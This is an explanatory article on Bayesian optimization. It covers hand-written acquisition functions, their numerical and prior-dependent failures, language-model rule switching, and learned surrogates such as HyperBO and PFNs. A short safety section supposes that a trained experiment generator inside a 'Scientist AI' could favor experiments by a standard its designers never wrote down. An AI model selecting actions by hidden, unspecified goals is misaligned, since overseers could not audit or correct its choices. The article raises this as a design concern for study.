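# Learned acquisition functions in Bayesian optimization

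## Bayesian optimization and the rule that picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best settings for a process when each trial is slow or expensive. The process might be a chemical reaction whose yield depends on temperature and solvent, or a machine-learning program whose accuracy depends on a few numbers chosen before training. Nobody has a formula linking the settings to the outcome, so the only way to find out how good a setting is is to run the experiment. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, puts the usual limit at a few hundred runs, with no more than about 20 quantities to adjust.

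The method goes back to work by Kushner in 1964 and Močkus in the 1970s. Many machine-learning researchers took it up after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) showed that it could tune learning algorithms as well as human experts, and sometimes better. In chemistry, *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes it as the algorithm of choice for many reaction-optimization tasks. It is also used in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists it among the methods commonly used to choose those experiments.

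In Bayesian optimization, a statistical model predicts the outcomes of possible experiments, and a short formula called the acquisition function, often a single line, uses those predictions to choose which experiment to run next. For half a century, people derived the formula by hand. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks to replace it, and more recently they have used language models to write it as code.

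### The loop

A laboratory might grow thin films of some electronic material. A recipe $x$ consists of a temperature, a gas flow and an annealing time, and the result $y$ is a numerical measure of the film's quality. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) divides Bayesian optimization into six steps, which for this laboratory are as follows.

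1. The laboratory runs a few initial experiments, often at random recipes, and records each recipe with its result.
2. A statistical model, the *surrogate*, takes in all the results so far. For any untried recipe it gives a prediction and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. The *acquisition function* converts each prediction into a score.
4. The computer searches for the recipe with the highest score.
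5. The laboratory runs that recipe and measures the film.
6. The new result joins the record, the surrogate updates its predictions, and the loop goes back to scoring.

The loop ends when the money runs out or the results stop improving. The laboratory then keeps the best recipe it has tried.

Step 4 is itself an optimization problem, but it takes little computation. The acquisition function is a formula, so the computer can evaluate it thousands of times and follow its slope uphill while the furnace is still cooling. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that when measurements are noisy, the loop will sometimes propose a recipe the laboratory has already run, because a repeat can show whether a good result was luck.

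The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each untried recipe, it gives a mean $\mu(x)$, which is the best guess at the result, and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which measures how far off that guess might be. Together they describe a bell curve, and if the model's assumptions hold, the true value lies within $1.96\,\sigma$ of $\mu$ with 95 percent probability. The main assumption is that similar recipes give similar results, so $\sigma$ is small near recipes the laboratory has run and grows with distance from them.

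### What the formulas reward

The best result observed so far is the *incumbent*, written $f^+$ below. It helps to measure a candidate's distance from the incumbent in units of its own uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{\sigma(x)}$$

Kushner's rule from 1964, *probability of improvement* (PI), scores a candidate by the chance that it beats the incumbent:

$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. The score does not depend on the size of the improvement, so a candidate that will almost certainly beat the incumbent by a tiny amount scores close to 1.

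*Expected improvement* (EI), the rule that Močkus proposed in 1975, does count the size. Frazier derives it by a thought experiment. Suppose the laboratory has one run left and must then hand over the best recipe it has actually tried. If the last result $f(x)$ beats the incumbent, the laboratory gains the difference; if not, it gains nothing, since it can still hand over the old recipe. EI is the average of that gain over everything the surrogate considers possible at $x$:

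$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^+,\, 0)\big] = \sigma(x)\,\big(z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. Snoek and colleagues preferred this rule because it behaves better than probability of improvement and leaves no parameter for the user to tune.

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) has such a parameter, a weight $\kappa$:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

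This scores each candidate by an optimistic estimate of its result, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of optimism. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain why the score needs both terms. Always running the recipe with the highest mean is too greedy, and the search tends to get stuck on a minor peak. Always running the recipe with the highest uncertainty wastes experiments on regions where no maximum could plausibly lie. (With a Gaussian process whose settings stay fixed, it even ignores the results: the order of experiments comes out the same whatever the laboratory measures.)

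Srinivas and colleagues also proved that if the combined rule increases $\kappa$ slowly, on a schedule they specify, the average gap between the true optimum and the settings tried shrinks towards zero with high probability. The proof covers several common types of Gaussian process. The schedule is cautious, starting $\kappa$ at about 4.4 for 1,000 candidates and a permitted failure probability of 10 percent.

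Two other rules are common. *Thompson sampling* draws one complete function at random from those still plausible under the surrogate, and runs the experiment at that function's peak. *Entropy search* scores an experiment by how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies, whether or not the result itself is good.

### Two candidates, different choices

Suppose the best film so far scores 1.0. Candidate A is a slight variation on that film's recipe, with $\mu = 1.05$ and $\sigma = 0.05$. Candidate B lies in a region that the laboratory has hardly tested, with $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.95 to 1.15 for A and from about 0.02 to 1.58 for B, so B could be useless or by far the best film the laboratory has grown.

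A's mean is one standard deviation above the incumbent ($z = 1$), and B's is half a standard deviation below it ($z = -0.5$). Expected improvement is then $0.05 \times (1 \times 0.841 + 0.242) = 0.054$ for A and $0.4 \times (-0.5 \times 0.309 + 0.352) = 0.079$ for B.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.31 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.054 | 0.079 | B |
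| Upper confidence bound, weight 2 | 1.15 | 1.60 | B |

(Anyone who checks these numbers against the closed formula printed in Frazier's tutorial will get 0.020 for A. The printed version goes wrong whenever $\mu$ exceeds the incumbent. The form in Snoek and colleagues gives 0.054, once the sign of $z$ is reversed, because they write it for minimizing.)

Every row of the table uses the same surrogate, so the rows disagree only because their rules differ. Expected improvement is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its average size when it happens, which is 0.84 times 0.064 for A and 0.31 times 0.26 for B. Probability of improvement leaves out the average size, which is larger for B, and therefore favors A.

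The choices also depend on parameters that the user sets. With a weight below about 0.71, the upper confidence bound switches to A. A common variant of probability of improvement uses the chance of beating the incumbent by at least some margin, and it switches to B for any margin above about 0.09. *Adaptive Parameter Optimization in Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives this variant as the standard form. Thompson sampling would run B about 27 percent of the time if the surrogate treats the two recipes as unrelated. The choice can also depend on how long each experiment takes. Snoek and colleagues propose dividing expected improvement by that time, and if B takes twice as long as A, B's score falls to 0.040 and A is chosen.

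Each formula encodes an idea of which experiments are worth trying, so the right choice depends on what the laboratory wants. Suppose it has one run left. If its customer will accept anything better than 1.0, it should run A. If it earns money in proportion to the improvement, expected improvement is the right rule and it should run B.

None of the formulas is exactly right when many experiments remain. Frazier notes that expected improvement and entropy search are both optimal when a single experiment remains, each by its own measure of success, but that nobody can show the same when more remain. Running B would also teach the laboratory something about all the recipes near B, and expected improvement does not count that information. The rule is called *myopic* because it counts only the result of the next experiment and ignores what that result makes possible later. A computer could in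 principle find the best plan for the whole budget by working backwards from the last experiment, but the number of possible futures grows so fast that the calculation is feasible only for tiny problems. Frazier found that the error and extra computation of approximate versions often cancel their benefit.

*α-PFN* (2026) calls expected improvement myopic and entropy search non-myopic, whereas Frazier's analysis treats both as planning one step ahead. The two descriptions are compatible because entropy search values an experiment for what it teaches about other settings, but still chooses as if the next experiment were the last. With a fixed weight, none of the formulas above takes the number of experiments left as an input, which is one reason for trying to learn a rule instead.

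### Vocabulary for learned rules

A *hand-written rule* is an acquisition function that people wrote as a formula, like those above. A *learned selection policy* is a trained network that does the same job. It may output scores, probabilities or the next experiment directly.

To compare rules, researchers mostly use *simple regret*, the gap between the true optimum and the best point found so far. If the best possible film would score 1.5 and the incumbent scores 1.0, simple regret is 0.5. Srinivas and colleagues use cumulative regret, which adds up each run's gap from the optimum. That suits advertising, where each bad choice loses money. A laboratory usually cares only about the final recipe, so poor films along the way do no harm beyond the cost of growing them. Computing either kind of regret requires the true optimum, which is unknown during a real optimization, so researchers measure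 regret on test problems where they already know the answer or can look it up in a table of past results.

*Meta-training* is training over many tasks so that the result works on a new one, and the *task distribution* is the family of tasks used. For the thin-film laboratory, one task would be one material, and the training set might consist of simulations of a few hundred other materials. In *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*, Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues (2019) meta-trained a network whose inputs included the current step number and the total budget. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect more numerical reward over a whole run. Each action was an experiment, and the reward was higher when the simple regret was lower.

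A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind large language models, takes in a sequence of items and computes how much each should influence the others. The items can be words or past experiments. *In-context* adaptation means that a trained network adjusts to a new problem by taking the new data as input, with no change to its weights. The network in *α-PFN* adapts this way. After one long round of training on synthetic data, it takes in the results so far and outputs an approximate entropy-search score for any candidate in a single pass.

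### Why the choice of rule matters for safety

A surrogate only predicts how each film will turn out. The preference for good films enters the loop through the acquisition function. Some AI safety researchers would like to build powerful scientific AI on prediction alone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a Scientist AI that estimates how probable statements are without favoring any answer for its consequences. But even accurate probabilities don't determine which experiment to run next, so a rule for choosing is still necessary.

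The rule that picks the next experiment can matter as much as the model that predicts its outcome. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test on biological data with Ibis0, a model that simulates the outcomes of experiments. The task was to settle a hypothesis rather than find an optimum, but both require choosing which experiment to run next. When the researchers prompted Ibis0 to pick an experiment, it did no better than naive strategies. When they instead used its predictions to compute expected information gain, an explicit formula similar to entropy search, the first experiment chosen yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best prompted model. On one of the datasets, Tahoe, the best formula-based and prompted choices were statistically tied.

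In that test, a formula that anyone can read chose the next experiment. The plan for Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a neural network instead. Because there are too many possible experiments to score one by one, a separately trained generator would propose them, and the predictor would screen out dangerous ones. The more information an experiment should yield, the more often the generator is meant to propose it. Reviewers can read that objective and object to it, but training could leave a network that favors experiments for reasons nobody specified. A system meant only to predict would then contain a part that selects actions in the world by a standard its designers could not find in the written objective.

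## How transparent hand-written rules are in practice

A hand-written rule is transparent in the sense that anyone can read the formula it uses to choose experiments. "Transparent" has at least three other meanings. A person might be able to recompute a proposed experiment's score by hand, or foresee which experiment the rule will choose, or mathematicians might have proved a theorem about how well the rule performs. The best-known rules do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

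| | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score recomputable by hand | Yes, given the mean, uncertainty and incumbent | Yes, given the mean, uncertainty and weight | No |
| Foreseeable choice | Between two given candidates, but not over a whole run | Partly: a larger weight never leads to a less uncertain choice | Rarely |
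| Theorem | Mostly unflattering | Average regret shrinks towards zero, under conditions | One-step optimality of the exact formula |

Even specialists can misjudge what a short formula will do. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) proved that when the surrogate can infer almost nothing about one recipe from another, the highest expected improvement (EI) lies close to the incumbent. Many researchers had believed nearly the opposite, that with many quantities to adjust, EI wastes experiments on the edges of the search space, where uncertainty is greatest. A 2017 thesis described this supposed problem when the formula was more than 40 years old. EI can still favor the edges, but for a different reason, which is that the surrogate treats some quantities as nearly irrelevant.

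Theorems are also a poor guide to which rule to use. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* shows that EI is far from optimal at identifying the best of a finite set of options with few measurements. The guarantee by Srinivas and colleagues for the upper confidence bound (UCB) holds only if UCB's weight follows their schedule and the surrogate's assumptions are right. Yet EI did clearly better than UCB across 50 test problems in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues, 2026).

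### Why entropy search needs approximations

Written as a formula, the entropy-search score of an experiment $x$ is

$$\mathrm{ES}(x) = H(x^* \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(x^* \mid D, (x,y))\big]$$

Here $x^*$ is the unknown location of the optimum, $D$ is the data so far, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is about as short as EI's, but to compute it, the software would have to update the surrogate separately for each possible result $y$ and work out where the peak would then probably lie. No closed formula gives the distribution of the location of a Gaussian process's peak.

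*α-PFN* describes the workarounds that researchers have built since 2012. *Predictive entropy search* starts from a symmetry: the result $y$ carries as much information about $x^*$ as $x^*$ carries about $y$. That allows an equivalent score:

$$H(y \mid D, x) - \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[H(y \mid D, x, x^*)\big]$$

The first term is easy to compute because $y$ follows a normal distribution. For the second, the software has to sample possible locations of the peak. It approximates random draws of whole functions from the surrogate by adding up random waves, then searches numerically for the highest point of each function. Next, it has to predict $y$ assuming that the peak is at $x^*$. That assumption constrains the function everywhere, so the software replaces it with a few manageable conditions, such as requiring the function at $x^*$ to be at least as high as the best result so far.

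*Max-value entropy search*, a later version, targets the height of the peak instead of its location, which is simpler because the height is a single number. It treats $y$ as following a bell curve with its upper tail cut off, an assumption that holds only if measurements are noise-free. *Joint entropy search*, another version, targets location and height together. The resulting distribution has no closed formula for its entropy either, so the software samples from it or replaces it with a bell curve of the same mean and variance.

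If the surrogate's own settings are uncertain, practitioners usually also compute the score under several plausible settings and average the scores. Averaging the models first and then computing one score would follow the theory more closely, but it is much harder.

Two programs can therefore both offer "entropy search" yet rank the same candidates differently. Failures are also hard to trace through so many layers. Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, reported that joint entropy search did well on one standard test function and failed on another "for some reason".

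### Two laboratories, one formula

EI has none of these layers, but its inputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the surrogate, and the surrogate depends on a choice that the formula doesn't mention. That choice is the *kernel*, a function that specifies how strongly the results of two recipes are correlated. A common one, the squared-exponential kernel, is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

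where $\ell$ is the *lengthscale*, roughly the distance over which results stay similar.

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, have the same data: one film grown at 500 °C and one at 700 °C. After rescaling, the results are −1 and +1. Both have furnaces that run from 500 to 900 °C and use EI with this kernel, no measurement noise, and a surrogate that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. North's lengthscale is 20 °C and South's is 200 °C.

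In North's surrogate, the two films are unrelated, and a result has almost no effect on predictions for temperatures more than 60 degrees away. Expected improvement (EI) is highest 18 degrees from the incumbent. South's surrogate fits a rising trend through both films, and EI is highest near 830 °C.

| Candidate | EI with North's kernel | EI with South's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 718 °C | 0.16 | 0.13 |
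| 830 °C | 0.08 | 0.47 |

North therefore makes a small variation on its best film, and South tries a temperature 130 degrees hotter. (For North, 682 °C scores the same as 718 °C to more digits than the computer keeps. Which one it runs depends on where the numerical search happens to start.)

An auditor who inspected only the acquisition function would find the same correct line of code in both laboratories. Scoring each laboratory's proposal with the other's surrogate, as in the table, shows that the disagreement comes from the kernel. The auditor would then ask where the lengthscale came from. Software normally fits it to the data, but two films are too few to determine it, because these results are only about 3.7 times as probable under North's lengthscale as under South's. With so little data, the fitted value depends heavily on the *prior*, a distribution that specifies which lengthscales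 are plausible before any results come in.

Fitting the model can also bias the search. EI needs an estimate of how much the function varies overall, and according to *A hierarchical expected improvement method for Bayesian optimization* (2019), plugging in the usual estimate makes the search rely too much on the fitted model and explore too little.

### Priors and software defaults

Hvarfner and colleagues showed how much the prior can matter. If each adjustable quantity runs from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random recipes grows with the square root of the number of quantities, $D$, but the conventional prior's most likely lengthscale is about 0.33 whatever $D$ is. With 20 quantities and a squared-exponential kernel, that lengthscale gives two typical recipes a correlation of about 3 in 10 million, so a result for one recipe has almost no effect on the surrogate's prediction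 for the other. In a simulation with 24 quantities and a slightly longer lengthscale, 0.5, even a surrogate with 5,000 results was not noticeably different from one that treats every recipe as unrelated to every other.

Their remedy was to multiply the prior's lengthscales by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of quantities being tuned. The most likely lengthscale is then 0.5 for 6 quantities and about 16 for 6,392, and the correlation between two typical recipes stays near 0.14 at any $D$. They also fixed the surrogate's overall variance instead of fitting it, which made results somewhat more stable.

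With those changes, ordinary Bayesian optimization was competitive with specialized methods for high-dimensional problems. It was tested on five realistic tasks with 124 to 6,392 variables, far above the usual limit of about 20. It came first by a wide margin on two, including the largest, and in the top two on the others. On five smaller tasks, the new prior never did worse than the conventional one and did substantially better on four. The conventional prior also did well on some of the larger tasks, and slightly better than the new one on a few.

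A good final result can hide how the rule searched. On a standard test function with six variables, the two priors gave almost equal final results. But Hvarfner and colleagues measured how far each experiment was from earlier ones, and found that under the conventional prior the run amounted to a random initial sample followed by 140 steps of local search. The formula is supposed to balance exploring and refining, but it hardly explored in that run.

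For most users, the software chooses the prior. BoTorch, a widely used open-source library, switched most of its models to the new kind of prior in September 2024, according to its *Changelog* (2024). A laboratory that upgraded that month could have received different proposals from the same script and data, so an auditor needs the version number as well as the name of the rule. BoTorch's source code still describes the conventional prior as the default for several models, in the same file that cites the paper by Hvarfner and colleagues.

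The right kernel is still an open question. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes a modified linear kernel, a much simpler model that standard references advise against. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls the success of the rescaled prior striking because the rest of the algorithm has barely changed since the 1970s. It also quotes Močkus, who wrote in 1974 that finding suitable priors was probably the most important problem in applying the method.

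### Finding the highest score

Once the surrogate is settled, the computer still has to find the candidate with the highest score. The score usually has many local peaks, and Geminiani and Klein (2026) note in *IQS-BO* that finding the best one often takes specialized sampling and repeated restarts. The standard method starts from several points and follows the slope uphill from each. Ament and colleagues found that with EI, the computer often can't detect a slope.

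If a candidate's predicted mean is 40 standard deviations below the incumbent ($z = -40$), its EI is positive but only about $10^{-351}$ times $\sigma$. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so the computer stores both the EI and its slope as zero. A search that follows the slope can't move from that point. If most starting points are like this, the best candidate the search finds is little more than the best of a random sample.

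EI is often zero or nearly flat in practice. On a simple one-dimensional example, Ament and colleagues found that it came out as exactly zero over a large part of the range. On a harder test function, as they added data and dimensions, its slope fell below $10^{-10}$ at most of the points they sampled. The problem gets worse as a run finds better points, because fewer candidates then have a real chance of beating the best one. Even on a smooth ten-dimensional bowl, which is easy to optimize, EI stopped making progress after about 75 results.

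Their repair, LogEI, maximizes the logarithm of EI and computes it directly, without computing EI first. When $z$ is very negative, the logarithm of $\mathrm{EI}/\sigma$ is approximately

$$-\frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{\log 2\pi}{2} - 2\log|z|$$

At $z = -40$ this is about −808, an ordinary number, and the slope there is steep. In theory, EI and LogEI pick the same candidate, because a logarithm rises whenever its input rises. In the experiments, however, LogEI kept improving on the bowl, and its lead over EI on the harder function grew with the number of dimensions. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also reports that LogEI solves many of EI's numerical problems. But LogEI can't make up for a poor surrogate, and on two of three high-dimensional problems Ament and colleagues found no significant difference.

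Software packages have tried to make the acquisition function easier to maximize by choosing better starting points for the search. Spearmint starts near the best point found so far, GPyOpt adds the best points to a random set, and BoTorch draws random points but favors those with high acquisition values. A search that starts only near the best point is a local search, even if the acquisition function has higher values elsewhere.

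Laboratories that run several experiments at once need another approximation, because EI for a batch generally has no closed-form formula. Software instead draws random outcomes from the surrogate and averages the improvement over them. If no experiment in the batch beats the incumbent in a given draw, that draw's contribution and its slope are both exactly zero, even in perfect arithmetic. The batch version of LogEI therefore replaces the sharp cutoff at zero with a smooth curve. This changes the objective slightly, but Ament and colleagues prove a bound on the difference. SABLE, the drug-design system in *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), uses this sampled and smoothed version when it optimizes a single property.

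### Systems that switch between written rules

Since no single rule is best on every problem, some systems use several and choose among them at each step. *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (2010) introduced one called GP-Hedge, which tracks how well each rule's proposals have turned out and picks a rule at random, favoring those with better records. The paper gave a theoretical bound and reported that GP-Hedge beat the best individual rule. According to scikit-optimize's documentation page *skopt.gp minimize*, GP-Hedge is the default there and chooses at random among EI, probability of improvement and a confidence bound at every step.

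LMABO, a system by Ngo and colleagues, uses a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose one of 12 hand-written rules before each experiment. The model receives a short text summary containing the number of experiments done and remaining, the incumbent, the distance from the last experiment to its nearest predecessor, and the surrogate's fitted lengthscales. It replies with the name of a rule and a brief justification. Ordinary software then maximizes that rule, or upper confidence bound (UCB) if the reply is invalid.

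On each of the 50 test problems, the researchers divided each method's total simple regret over the run by that of the best method, so lower is better and an average of 1.0 would mean being the best on every problem. LMABO averaged 1.21. The best fixed rule, EI, averaged 1.34, and UCB averaged 1.75. GP-Hedge, at 1.45, was no better than picking one of the 12 rules at random each time (1.43), a much weaker result than in 2010. LogEI scored 1.36, about the same as EI. These runs lasted only 50 or 100 steps, which may be too short for EI's vanishing slopes to affect its results much. The menu also lists EI and LogEI as separate options, so some of the model's switches are between two ways of computing the same rule.

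Each rule the language model can choose has a written objective, and an auditor with the logs can recompute the score of any chosen experiment. But there is no written standard for switching between rules, so predicting the next experiment requires predicting the model's reply. The prompt partly explains the switching, because it tells the model to avoid rules that have failed to improve the incumbent. When the researchers removed that instruction, the average rose to 1.92, far worse than choosing at random. Much of LMABO's success therefore depends on this human-written advice.

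The justifications are weaker evidence. Ngo and colleagues found that words such as "exploration" and "stagnation" tend to appear with the more exploratory rules, and they conclude that the justifications can help people understand the choices. But the model writes the choice and the justification in the same reply, so they could match even if the stated reason had no influence on the choice. The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which they altered the numbers in the summary and checked whether the choice changed. Early in a run, the model responded to changes in any of the information, but near the end it responded mostly to changes in the incumbent.

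### Finding and repairing a fault

The strongest argument for hand-written rules is that people can find out why they fail and fix them. Ament and colleagues traced EI's poor results to the arithmetic, fixed it, and proved that the rule still ranked candidate points the same way. They also read the code of HEBO, another optimization package, and found a missing constant in its approximation to the logarithm of EI. Below $z = -6$, the result was off by as much as 1.02, or a factor of about 2.8 in EI itself. Adding the constant leaves a much smaller approximation error.

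This is possible because researchers can change one part of the procedure while keeping the others fixed. Hvarfner and colleagues kept the acquisition function and changed the surrogate's prior, whereas Ament and colleagues kept the surrogate and changed how the computer evaluates the score. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) tests two parts of LogEI separately, using one version with only the logarithm and another with only the careful arithmetic. Zhou et al. (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, changed the EI formula itself to handle noisy measurements and proved a regret bound for the new version.

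Still, a readable formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault quickly. EI dates from the 1970s, and as far as Ament and colleagues could tell in 2023, every existing implementation still had numerical problems of this kind. The optimizer SMAC had included a much more stable logarithmic version by 2011, but many other packages kept using the less stable one.

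## Which part is learned: the model of the data or the choice of experiment

The surrogate and the acquisition function are separate parts, so researchers can replace either one with a trained network. They have tried four arrangements so far.

With a *learned surrogate*, training shapes the predictions, and a hand-written rule such as expected improvement (EI) picks the experiment. With an *approximated rule*, a network estimates the score that a known formula would give, usually because the formula takes too long to compute. With a *learned rule*, the surrogate is an ordinary statistical model, and a network uses its predictions to choose the experiment. MetaBO, the network that Volpp and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, works this way, and so does FSAF, from *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2021). In an *end-to-end system*, a single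 network takes past results and picks the next experiment without a separate surrogate. NAP, OptFormer and FIBO are examples. IQS-BO, by Geminiani and Klein, comes in versions with and without a surrogate.

| Arrangement | What training determines | What people can still read | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned surrogate | The predictions | The rule that chooses experiments | HyperBO, FSBO, PFNs4BO |
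| Approximated rule | A fast estimate of a known score | The formula for that score | α-PFN |
| Learned rule | The choice, given the predictions | The surrogate and the training objective | MetaBO, FSAF, IQS-BO with a surrogate |
| End-to-end system | Everything between the data and the choice | The training objective | NAP, OptFormer, FIBO, IQS-BO without a surrogate |

### Learning a surrogate from past tasks

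The laboratories North and South disagreed about the next film because two results were too few to determine the lengthscale. Past experiments on similar materials might have settled the question. HyperBO, which Wang, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization*, introduced, uses such data to choose the whole prior. It treats the past functions and the new one as independent draws from a single unknown Gaussian process, and looks for the mean function $m$ and kernel $k$ that make the past data most probable. With data $D_1, \dots, D_N$ from $N$ past tasks, it minimizes

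$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(D_i \mid m, k)$$

HyperBO then freezes the result, so new measurements update the predictions through the usual Gaussian-process equations but no longer change the kernel. It chooses experiments with a hand-written rule, which was probability of improvement with a margin in most of the tests. To test the method on neural-network tuning, the researchers collected about 50,000 training runs from 24 tasks. On average, HyperBO found good settings at least three times as efficiently as the best competing method.

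FSBO, from Wistuba and Grabocka (2021), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates*, learns a *deep kernel*. A small neural network $\varphi$ converts each recipe into a list of numbers, and a standard kernel compares the lists:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k(\varphi(x), \varphi(x'))$$

FSBO can treat two recipes with very different settings as similar if they performed similarly in past tasks. It chooses the next experiment using ordinary expected improvement (EI). On one of three tuning problems, FSBO's average regret after 100 runs was 0.36, compared with 0.65 for a standard Gaussian process whose starting settings were chosen in the same way.

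Unlike HyperBO, FSBO keeps adjusting its network as results from the new task arrive. Wistuba and Grabocka found that without this fine-tuning, the learned prior was so strong that the search concentrated on regions already known to be good and could get stuck at a local peak. Wang and colleagues preferred to freeze the surrogate to avoid using the same results both to adjust the model and as evidence for it. They showed that a Gaussian process fitted to just three results could make wrong predictions about the rest of the function with low uncertainty. But that model had not been pre-trained on past tasks, so the example doesn't show that fine-tuning a pre-trained surrogate is harmful.

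Both methods need past tasks with the same adjustable quantities. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization on Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (Fan, Han and Wang, 2023) removes that restriction. Its network takes each quantity's type (discrete or continuous) and the number of quantities of each type in the task, and outputs a prior for that quantity's lengthscale. Hvarfner and colleagues made a similar choice by hand when they scaled lengthscales with the number of quantities.

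### Prior-data fitted networks

HyperBO learns the prior and updates it with exact equations. With a *prior-data fitted network* (PFN), people write the prior and a transformer learns to do the updating. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which trains the network as follows.

1. A program draws a random function from the prior. It might pick a lengthscale at random and then draw a function from a Gaussian process with that lengthscale.
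2. The program evaluates the function at random points and hides some of the results.
3. The network takes in the visible results $D$ and the location $x$ of a hidden one, and outputs a probability distribution $q(y \mid x, D)$ for the hidden result.
4. The training software computes the loss, $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, at the true value of $y$ and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

After millions of repetitions, training ends and the weights stay fixed. A laboratory can then enter its own results as $D$, and one pass through the network gives a prediction for any untried recipe.

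This procedure never computes the exact Bayesian answer, but the network's output still approaches it. Suppose many of the random functions produce nearly the same visible data, and the hidden result beats the incumbent in 70 percent of them. The network can't tell these cases apart from its input, so it minimizes its average loss by predicting a probability of 0.7. That is also the Bayesian answer, because 70 percent of the functions from the prior that fit the data give an improvement.

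In general, if $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the exact Bayesian prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + \text{constant}$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Reducing the loss therefore brings the network's prediction closer to the Bayesian prediction on average. The two match exactly only if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best weights. The loss averages over datasets drawn from the prior, so errors on data that the prior almost never produces barely affect it.

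*PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) compared a PFN with the exact prediction of a Gaussian process with fixed settings, which is easy to compute. The PFN's mean and confidence range were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match was poor after 100,000 training datasets or fewer and close after 20 million or more. Similarly, *Universal priors* (2026) found that, on a different statistical problem, a pre-trained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate when tested on data from its training distribution.

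PFNs4BO replaces the surrogate with such a network. The network outputs a kind of histogram, with a probability for each range of results, from which EI can be calculated exactly. In a comparison with a Gaussian process on 3,000 test problems drawn from the prior, most runs were ties, and the PFN won slightly more of the rest than the Gaussian process did. The best PFN beat the standard methods on two of three collections of real tuning problems. On the third, it did about as well as the strongest competitor or slightly worse, unless it started from a single, specially chosen point.

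The main advantage of a PFN is that its prior can be any program that generates functions. For example, researchers added irrelevant variables to the training data, and performance improved on large search spaces. This assumption would be hard to express in a kernel, but anyone can read it in the program. It is much harder to follow how the network gets from a particular dataset to a prediction, although an auditor can compare its predictions with those of an exact or slower method where one exists.

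### A correct formula with a wrong surrogate

A learned surrogate can steer the experiments even when the rule is written and the software computes it correctly. Wang and colleagues proved a result that shows how. They considered a finite set of recipes and $N$ past tasks in which every recipe had been measured. When the laboratory chooses its $t$-th experiment, the learned surrogate's mean is right on average, but its variance is too small:

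$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{\text{learned}}(x)\big] = \frac{N - t}{N}\,\sigma^2_{\text{true}}(x)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$ is the variance that the correct prior would give. With ten past tasks, the surrogate's variance is on average only half the correct variance by the fifth experiment. As results come in, its estimated uncertainty shrinks even though the proven limit on its error grows.

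An error of this size changes the choice between candidates A and B in the thin-film example. With the correct uncertainties, EI was 0.054 for A, the small variation on the best film, and 0.079 for B, the film from a little-tested region. Halving both variances without changing the means gives 0.051 for A and 0.040 for B, so the laboratory runs A instead of B. The choice changes even though the EI formula is the same and nobody trained the surrogate to prefer familiar recipes.

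If far more than 5 percent of measurements fall outside the surrogate's 95 percent range, the laboratory has evidence that the surrogate is overconfident. But the rule also determines where the laboratory measures. If overconfidence keeps the search close to A, the laboratory may never test the predictions around B.

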